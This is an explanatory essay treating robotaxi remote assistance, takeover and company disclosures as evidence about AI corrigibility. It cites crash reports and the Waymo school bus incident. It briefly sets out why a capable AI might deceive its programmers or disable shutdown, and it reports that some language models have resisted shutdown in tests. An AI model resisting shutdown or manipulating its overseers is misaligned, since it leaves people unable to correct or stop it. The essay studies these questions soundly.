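# Remote Assistance and Human Takeover in Robotaxi Fleets as Evidence on Corrigibility

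## What corrigibility means and how people can intervene in a driverless car

An AI system is corrigible if it lets its overseers correct, redirect or shut it down and does not work against them. AI safety researchers introduced the idea with very capable future systems in mind. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, are far more limited, but they are already in use. Passengers, police officers, firefighters, and company employees watching through cameras from another state sometimes need to stop or redirect them. The robotaxis' record is public evidence of how well people can correct an autonomous machine in ordinary use.

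### Corrigibility and interruptibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out four requirements for a corrigible system. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least notify the programmers. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any system it builds must be corrigible too.

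This definition responds to a worry about incentives. Suppose a system always picks the action it expects to score highest on some fixed measure of success. If it is switched off, it can do nothing more to raise the score, and if the programmers give it a new measure, it will stop pursuing the old one. Both outcomes are usually bad by its current measure, so a system able to plan around its programmers has a reason to do so, even if it understands that they wrote the measure wrongly. Soares and colleagues think that adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button is a poor fix, because the system would still gain by finding a trick the penalties do not cover. They wanted a design in which the incentive never arises, but none of the formulas they tried met all their requirements.

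Interruptibility is narrower than corrigibility. It means that a person can halt or redirect the system in time, whatever the system's reasons for complying. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) similarly looks at shutdown alone, setting aside deception, repair and preservation. It also ties the shutdown requirement to stated circumstances, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different ones. For example, people want a car to stop when they tell it to, but would prefer that it not stop on a level crossing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents (software that acts as well as answers), with human oversight as a separate entry. Formal work often handles interruptibility and corrigibility together, and *Core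 Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) covers both in a single theorem.

In practice, corrigibility and interruptibility do not always occur together. A system that would resist shutdown but cannot prevent it is interruptible without being corrigible, which Soares and colleagues call unwise. A system that would not resist may still be impossible to interrupt because the radio link has dropped, nobody answers the telephone, or the order arrives two seconds late. The second problem is more pressing for robotaxis.

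### The vocabulary of automated driving

Most of the terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. It is a voluntary document from SAE International, an association of engineers, and it defines terms without setting safety requirements. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled human could).

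An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes decisions about where and when to travel, so a company can send a robotaxi to a different address without taking over any of the driving. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the ADS requests it. A Level 4 ADS doesn't need this person because it can bring the vehicle to a safe enough stop on its own. However, it drives only under conditions its designers have specified, such as within a particular part of a city. SAE International gives a ride-hailing car that runs without a driver inside a fixed area as an example of Level 4.

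In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends the vehicle information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. SAE International gives two examples. In one, a car reports that it cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and a remote assistant provides a new path around them. In the other, a car stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to continue.

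Remote assistance is therefore poorly suited to emergencies. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition. The car also tends to start the process. Under the best practice published by AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, the vehicle requests help when it meets one of a set of "triggers". Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that the danger is a car that should call for help but does not, because it "is driving confused without realizing it". He does not consider frequent calls a safety problem in themselves.

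In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS. Many people call this teleoperation, but SAE International avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The movement that gets it there, such as pulling over to the kerb, is the minimal risk manoeuvre. That term comes from BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), and J3016 has no entry for it. If the ADS stops working, for instance because it loses backup power, it cannot perform the manoeuvre or achieve the condition. The vehicle may then fall back on what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, a controlled stop wherever the car is.

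The name "minimal risk condition" is misleading. As Koopman noted in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), it means only that the car is stopped and stable, not that overall risk is as low as possible. J3016 lets the term cover anything from halting in the current lane to driving back to the depot. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) compares two cases. If a car's driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best that any system could do. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best that this particular ADS can do, but a working ADS would have reached the shoulder. The essay therefore separates the "attainable" condition from the "expected" one and counts the deer case as a failure of the ADS, though not always a blameworthy one. Without this kind of distinction, an ADS that can only stop in its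 lane would always reach a minimal risk condition by definition.

Even the stricter version covers only the car's own situation. A robotaxi could meet it by stopping off the road with its hazard lights flashing, even if it blocked the exit of a fire station.

### Who can intervene

Six kinds of people or bodies can try to stop or redirect a driverless car.

- A passenger can demand a stop, for example with an emergency lever, and the ADS then either reaches a minimal risk condition or halts in its path.
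- A remote agent can advise the ADS and, at a company that permits it, drive the car from a distance.
- The operator's fleet control can hold vehicles back from service, change their trips or withdraw them from the road.
- A roadside crew working for the operator can travel to a stranded car and recover it.
- A first responder (a police officer, firefighter or ambulance worker at the scene) can signal to the car, telephone the operator or, if the vehicle allows it, carry out an on-scene takeover, which means switching off automated driving and moving the car by hand.
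- A public authority can restrict or suspend the operator's permission to run and, where the law and the technology provide for it, send an emergency geofence, an electronic instruction telling vehicles to leave or avoid an area.

These people may be far apart. When Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco, its remote assistance contractors worked in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away by Koopman's estimate. A separate group of contractors provided support on the streets, and two state agencies issued the permits.

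Several of the six can affect a moving car only through the ADS. Under J3016, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is creating a condition for the ADS to sense, rather than driving remotely. The officer's legal authority over traffic therefore has no effect on the car until the software recognises the signal. The passenger's lever and the remote assistant's advice also work through the software. In remote driving and on-scene takeover, a human does the driving, although the car still has to hand over control.

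How quickly a driving system must disengage when asked depends on its level of automation. Under J3016, a system at Levels 1 to 3 disengages immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the automated driving system (ADS) may delay, and a designer may rule out human takeover to reduce the risk of a crash. SAE International's reasons are sensible. A car halfway round a tight bend should keep steering until someone takes over, and a car in a fast, closely spaced convoy should leave the convoy before it disengages. Still, the most automated vehicles have the weakest requirement to yield at once, and the ability to delay a careless request also allows them to delay an urgent one.

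### What robotaxis can show, and the main limit

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Its service had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulatory data (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). At that volume, even rare failures occur, and they happen on the street where people can see them.

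Some robotaxi incidents are documented in detail. After a Cruise car struck a pedestrian in 2023, the company commissioned outside reports that were detailed enough for Koopman to reconstruct the crash to fractions of a second. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, has examined an incident in which a Waymo vehicle acted on wrong information from a remote worker.

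*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator's staff asked refused to disclose how often their remote workers help the vehicles. Without that figure, the known incidents can show how an intervention fails but not what share of interventions fail. They also overrepresent failures, because nobody investigates a car that stopped when someone told it to.

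The main limit of robotaxis as evidence on corrigibility is that today's vehicles have no known motive to resist being stopped. Soares and colleagues wrote that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that the difficulty begins when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating its programmers or building a successor without a button. Nothing suggests that a robotaxi's driving system weighs such options. Some language models, by contrast, have resisted shutdown in tests, although Thorstad doubts that the results support fears of catastrophe. Robotaxis can therefore show whether the links, staffing, controls, training and rules needed for human intervention work, but not whether an AI system would be willing to accept the order.

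Robotaxis provide evidence mostly about the first of the four requirements for corrigibility, tolerating correction. They bear on the requirement about broken safety measures in only one way. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often respond to a lost or slow remote link by seeking a minimal risk condition, so the failure of one means of correction at least brings the car to a stop. The cars provide almost no evidence about deception or about whether a system would pass these traits to its successors.

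We can compare incidents by asking who tried to intervene, through what channel, what the vehicle did, and what consequences the delay or stop had. In SAE International's example of the empty bag, a remote assistant intervened through the car's cameras and a data link, the car drove on, and the consequence was a short wait. Real incidents are more complicated because several people may try to intervene at once, each with a different channel and a different view of the scene. The vehicle's response has to be kept separate from the consequences, because a car can do exactly what someone told it to do and still cause harm if the instruction was wrong or the car stopped in a bad place.

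## Waymo, Tesla and others: advice the car may refuse, and remote control as a last resort

In letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026, seven American companies described how remote staff help their driverless vehicles. Six of them (Waymo, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and the trucking company Aurora) wrote that these staff advise the vehicle but do not drive it, and that the automated driving system may reject the advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares these workers to the dispatchers who pass information to human truck drivers. Tesla's staff also give advice, but as a last resort they may drive the car at low speed.

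### A Waymo request, step by step

The ADS requests help when it encounters something ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks with an unusual arrangement of cones. The ADS may need to confirm which lane the cones close, so it sends that question to Waymo's remote assistance staff. Software routes the question to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of request.

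While the ADS waits for an agent to reply, it stays in control and keeps working on the problem, driving on or standing still depending on the scene. If traffic moves or the car gets a better view, the ADS may no longer need an answer. Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves a "vast majority" of its requests before an agent replies. The ADS sends some requests only as a precaution, even though it could confidently proceed.

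If the question is still open, the agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the ADS has detected. The agent can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The agent may then report that a lane is closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a truck needs room on a blocked, narrow street, and the agent guides the car to use a private driveway, which the ADS normally avoids. Many requests are much simpler, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or the cabin is clean.

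The ADS then compares the answer with what its sensors currently detect. It can follow the advice, delay following it or refuse it. In a video cited in Waymo's letter, the ADS receives a suggested route but detects a cyclist about to cross it. The car waits until the road clears, reverses to make room and then accepts the agent's proposal to rejoin the road. If the ADS finds no safe way forward, the car stops. It may later resume driving by itself, or a roadside crew may have to drive it away.

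Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The agent then returns to a common pool, and the agent's next request may come from any car in the fleet.

Agents do not watch cars between requests. Ryan McNamara, the Waymo vice president who signed the letter, rejected Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish. Ordinary remote help begins only when the car requests it, so the confused car that worried Koopman would get none.

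After a collision, a Waymo car sends an alert that should reach an operator in about a tenth of a second, and the car pulls over whether or not anyone confirms the crash. A separate senior group called the Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, then deals with the police, the passenger and any towing.

### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* encouraged the reading that each agent oversees that many cars by describing the 70 agents as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis".

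Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives a misleading ratio. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including any that are charging, parked or in the workshop. The 70 agents include members of the Event Response Team, who may be busy with a crash, and agents whom Waymo has certified for only some kinds of request. No agent has a fixed set of cars. Waymo told Markey that its ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential, and *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that the company also keeps the number of vehicles in service private.

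Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in February, or about 24,000 miles an hour averaged over day and night. If the cars averaged 15 mph, which is only an assumption, about 1,600 would have been moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each of the 70 agents. This ratio is little help in judging whether 70 agents are enough, because that depends on how often the cars request help, how long each answer takes and whether too many requests arrive at once, as they did in San Francisco in December 2025.

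The fleet had grown to at least 4,000 by October, but no newer count of agents appears to be public. Waymo expects requests to grow more slowly than mileage because improvements to the ADS have reduced requests per mile, so the staff may not have to grow in proportion to the fleet.

About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and agent is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for the Philippine ones, so sending the picture and getting an answer back adds roughly 0.3 or 0.5 seconds to each exchange. A car at 25 mph covers about 18 feet in half a second. If the agent takes five seconds to look and reply, the car could cover another 180 feet.

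The overseas delay is two-thirds higher than the domestic one, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complained, but the difference is a tenth of a second, which matters little when the agent needs several seconds and the ADS is still driving. Delay is a bigger problem for remote driving, where the person needs to see the effect of each turn of the wheel. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that nobody has identified an equivalent threshold for remote assistance. The delays are also medians, which don't show the worst cases. Markey asked for worst-case figures, and Waymo gave none in its letter. Waymo did explain that agents must escalate a case if the delay becomes significant, and that the ADS looks for a place to pull over if the connection is unstable.

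Markey's staff also objected that the agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, retrains all agents every six months and reserves the most complex work for staff in the United States. The objection has some merit because agents sometimes have to interpret signs, lane closures and traffic rules, and local knowledge matters more for that than a fast connection.

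### Moving a stuck car

Waymo has built one tool for cases where the ADS cannot find a way to follow advice. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road and is still partly in the traffic lane, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo disclosed in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

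Waymo does not count this as remote driving. The case is borderline, because a distant person chooses when the car moves and the car steers at a preset angle. But the person does not steer continuously or react to traffic, and the low speed makes serious harm unlikely. The tool also shows that advice alone may not be enough, since Waymo's engineers expected that a car might someday stop beside fast traffic and fail to clear the lane by itself.

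Tesla gives its remote operators more power. When the ADS or a passenger requests help, an operator can talk to the passenger, advise the car, or change its path or destination. The operator can also nudge the car a short way forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, and reboot its systems. If all of this fails, Tesla authorises the operator to take direct control.

According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the ADS grants access, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Tesla wrote elsewhere in the letter that direct control starts only from a standstill, so the 2 mph figure may allow for a car that is barely rolling. The software also checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the vehicle before it accepts commands. Tesla's reason for having the feature is that an operator can promptly move a car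 out of a bad position instead of waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

Under these conditions, operators cannot use remote control as an emergency brake. If a Tesla is heading toward a hazard at 30 mph, an operator cannot take control until the ADS has slowed the car almost to a stop. Operators also cannot connect to a car at will, because Tesla's software assigns them to cars that have requested help. The commands Tesla named in its letter do not include an order to stop, although Tesla gave them only as examples.

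The requirement for the ADS to grant access creates another weakness. It protects against an operator who tries to seize control at a bad moment, but a fault in the ADS could also prevent the handover. Someone would then have to go to the car, and that person would have fewer options with Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records that they have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. A police officer or recovery worker cannot climb in and drive one with ordinary controls, so the remote operator becomes more important.

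### Crashes with a Tesla operator in control

Remote operators have driven two Teslas into objects, according to federal crash reports. Companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, but Tesla kept its crash descriptions from the public until May 2026, when their release revealed the remote driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that both cars had a safety monitor inside and no passengers.

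In July 2025 a monitor in Austin asked for help because the ADS would not move forward. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In January 2026 another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and scraped a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026).

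The next crash happened in Houston in May 2026, with nobody in the car. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), the car had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed remote help to get out. It went onto a grassy slope and struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator continued the recovery. Tesla reported only property damage for this crash and the one in January.

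*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, gives a later and higher count of five crashes with a remote operator driving. In four of them, according to the crash reports, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Tesla reported all five with the ADS "verified engaged", and two of the reports identify the remote operator only in the written description, not in the field meant for that purpose. A count based on the coded fields alone would therefore miss some remote-driving crashes.

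In these cases the human was able to intervene, but the intervention went wrong. The 10 mph cap probably limited the damage, since the three crashes with published details happened at 9 mph or less, but it did not stop the operators from hitting fixed objects. In its letter, Tesla described a "safety envelope" around remote commands, but the requirements it listed concern speed, acceleration, connection quality and vehicle condition, and would not necessarily make the car brake for a fence.

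The crash reports cannot be used to calculate how often remote driving fails, because Tesla does not disclose how often operators do it. The reports also omit successful recoveries because they cover only crashes, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek remarked. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* also warns that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

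Comparison with other companies has similar limits. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. These companies do not let remote staff drive, so the result supports their descriptions of their own systems. It does not show that advice is safer, because the count would not include a crash that followed bad advice. Waymo described its 2 mph tool as a way to get a car off a high-speed road, although Electrek wrote that the tool fits the Houston situation almost exactly. If advice failed, a car stuck in a dead end would presumably have to wait for a crew.

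### How the other designs differ

The other five companies rule out remote driving, but they divide the work between human and vehicle differently. The table combines the letters with figures that several companies later gave to Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does if the link fails or nobody answers | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise and propose paths; prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | Keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
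| Tesla | Advise, send short commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Not described | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | Can operate without the link and pull over by itself | Worst case 333 ms |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest others | Not described | Usually 100 to 140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve or change a plan; direct the car to move or stop | Performs a minimal risk manoeuvre | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
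| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state after a total loss of connection | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Give information and advice to trucks | Performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway | Not given |

A Motional car typically stops or slows to a crawl before a remote agent gets involved. It sends the agent a description of the problem and its own plan, and the agent either approves the plan or offers another, such as two lane changes to get round a crowded pick-up area. Because the car is usually stationary, a slow answer delays the trip but adds little danger. Agents can also direct a car to move or to stop safely near an emergency scene or in other unusual conditions, though the ADS still decides how to carry out the instruction. Motional described its remote stop more clearly than any other company did.

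May Mobility requires a remote agent and the ADS to agree on any choice outside the vehicle's pre-approved range of behaviour. The agent approves or suggests a choice, and the ADS must then validate it and may adjust, delay or reject it. The system also blocks expired commands, so a late answer cannot take effect after the scene has changed.

Zoox plans for staff shortages as well as bad connections. It tracks how busy its remote workers are and can bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. These measures make it less likely that cars needing help will outnumber the workers available. Zoox gave no figures for how often this happens.

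Aurora goes furthest in planning for a remote specialist who doesn't answer. Under its safety requirements, a failure to answer should not affect the truck's safety, whatever the reason. The stakes are higher for Aurora because a driverless truck on a freeway may be moving too fast to wait for help in its lane.

Markey's staff regard the lost-link procedures as evidence that the vehicles depend on humans. They argue that a car that stops whenever it cannot reach an agent needs that agent to deal with dangerous or uncertain situations. Motional said it stops its cars "out of an abundance of caution" and to keep track of the fleet. Both accounts can be partly right, because a car may be able to stop safely without human help and still need that help to start moving again. But if the only place it can stop is dangerous, it needs help to reach safety. Markey's staff point out that the companies,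 in their assurances, assume the car can always get off the road unaided.

### What the companies withheld

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles started remote assistance sessions and in what share of those sessions a human changed the vehicle's plan. No company supplied the figures.

Waymo called its figures on remote assistance requests trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors. It also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the ADS performs, since most requests need no human answer. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes quickly and that companies have no standard way to measure it, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, and offered a private briefing on proprietary details. Tesla skipped the question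 and referred in general terms to trade secrets.

The lack of a common measure is a difficulty, because one company might count every automatic query and another only those a person answered. But Markey had already addressed much of Waymo's objection in the second half of his question, where he asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the plan. A company could answer that part without counting every precautionary query as a human intervention.

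Motional came closest to answering. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%. This suggests that its vehicles have become better at getting around obstacles. The shares don't show whether the vehicles need help more or less often, because the total number of interactions is unknown.

Markey accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency". His office argued that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that secrecy was especially worrying at Tesla because its operators can drive the cars remotely. Axios reported that he asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing legislation. Even if frequent requests for help are not dangerous in themselves, as Koopman holds, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has enough staff, or how heavily its service relies on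 them, without knowing how often cars request it.

The companies also did not disclose how often the ADS rejects advice or how often those rejections turn out to be right. These figures matter more for human correction, but Markey did not ask for them directly.

### Should the car have the final say?

One reason to let the car refuse advice is that the agent's information is out of date. If an agent takes three seconds to decide, then with Motional's delays the advice reaches the car about 3.4 seconds after the picture it is based on. In that time, a cyclist riding at 12 mph moves roughly 60 feet, and the car's sensors track the cyclist throughout. Zoox likewise wrote to Markey that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk.

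Refusal also limits what an intruder could do. Aurora's trucks accept no remote commands for steering, braking or acceleration, so someone who broke into the system could not drive one away. An intruder might still send false advice. Aurora and Waymo both rely on the ADS to reject anything unsafe, so this protection depends on how reliably the ADS detects unsafe advice.

Human error is the third reason, and the Tesla crashes are the best evidence for it. An ADS that kept control and checked each movement might have refused to drive into the fence or the barricade. It might also have not moved at all, since the operator in the July crash took over because the ADS would not go forward.

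However, a car can also be wrong and refuse correct advice. The ADS often requests help because it is uncertain about the scene, then uses the same sensors and software to judge the reply. In SAE International's example of the empty bag, the assistant can see that the object is harmless. If the ADS still classifies it as a solid obstacle, a strict safety check will reject the advice to drive on. The car is therefore most likely to overrule the assistant when its perception is wrong, which is also when the assistant's judgement is most valuable.

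Such a refusal usually causes a delay, because the car stays where it is until a crew comes to fetch it. The delay may be acceptable on a quiet street but not when the car is blocking a fire engine. Of the seven companies, only Tesla described a way for a remote person to take over the driving when the ADS does not follow advice, and even then the ADS must first grant access.

Designers gave the car the power to decline a proposed path so that it could avoid collisions, so using that power is not resisting shutdown in the sense that worried Soares and colleagues. It would be more troubling if the car refused to stop than if it refused to move. A possible compromise would let the car reject an instruction to drive towards something its sensors detect, but make an instruction to stop binding. This would still need exceptions, because a binding order could halt a car on a level crossing, and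 an intruder who could issue such orders could stop a whole fleet in traffic.

Letting the car reject advice also does little to protect against some kinds of bad advice. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. An ADS can check a proposed path for cyclists and parked cars, but when it requests help with a question it could not resolve, it has a harder time checking the answer. Markey's staff doubted the assurance for this reason, citing a Waymo car in Austin that passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it the wrong answer.

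## Austin, January 2026: the car asked, and the human gave the wrong answer

The school bus incident that Markey's staff cited happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it partly from video and gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

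A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, which has no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo coming from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.

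The stopped Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The agent's wrong answer was the only failure. The link worked, an agent was available, and the car acted on the reply. The NTSB has not published how long the agent took to reply or what the agent's screen showed.

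Markey's staff asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Either problem would be more likely with an agent in the Philippines, but this one was in Michigan and so presumably had an American licence. Delay is also an unlikely cause, because the car was stationary and the stop arms were still out after the answer arrived. Moving all of Waymo's remote work to the United States would not have prevented this error.

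### Nineteen violations, a software fix and a recall

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report about a car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off.

Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. The school district had used them to count 19 violations by Waymo cars when its lawyers wrote to the company on 20 November (Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025)). In one case, the car drove on while a child who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of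 those cars may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo installed it in stages until 17 November.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a conflict between two aims. The automated driving system (ADS) is supposed to stay stopped for a loading school bus, but also to keep out of the way of buses. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how the ADS predicts what other vehicles will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo fixed the fault by making the ADS give priority to staying stopped.

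Koopman objected in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that this explanation does not match the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. The violations continued. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, a district official said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that another Waymo passed a bus on 25 March.

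In its November letter, the district also demanded that Waymo keep its whole fleet off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026).

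The January incident happened during those hours, so a pause would have prevented it, though Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day. Nothing about the cars prevented a pause, but Waymo declined, and the district apparently had no direct way to force one.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, defended the company by expressing confidence that its cars outperform human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Human drivers often break this law, and the district has issued more than 7,000 violations. But Koopman's rough estimate is that about 1% of Austin's human drivers had been caught, while Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars had 24 violations. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car and so meets more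 buses.

Koopman's other figure, which is more relevant to correction, is that about 98% of the drivers the district penalised in the first semester did not receive a second penalty. Unlike a fine, which changes one driver's behaviour, a software update should change every car in the fleet at once, but Waymo's update did not end the violations.

### No official cause yet

Neither federal agency appears to have published a finding on the cause. The NTSB described the agent's wrong answer but wrote that it was still determining the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed the case under "Ongoing Investigations" in April 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12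 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The report will probably include safety recommendations, but the NTSB cannot enforce them.

NHTSA, which can press for a recall, opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix therefore did not solve the whole problem, but it may have helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period since then is much longer, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them less frequent. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

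Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure, since a car that passes a bus that has no camera may never be cited.

Waymo has had similar trouble elsewhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in late November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

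### Why the car drove on

The Austin car did not ignore the bad advice, although the companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would. Waymo itself claimed only that the ADS "can also reject" suggestions "if it deems it appropriate", which is consistent with what happened. One incident cannot show how often cars act on bad advice.

A check for collisions would probably not have helped. Waymo argued in its recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while driving past a stopped bus. But the law requires drivers to stop even when the road looks clear, since a child may run out from behind the bus. An ADS that checks advice only by looking for people and objects in its path could therefore approve the move the law forbids. To reject the agent's "No", the car needed its own reading of the lights and stop arms, and a reason to trust that reading over the agent's.

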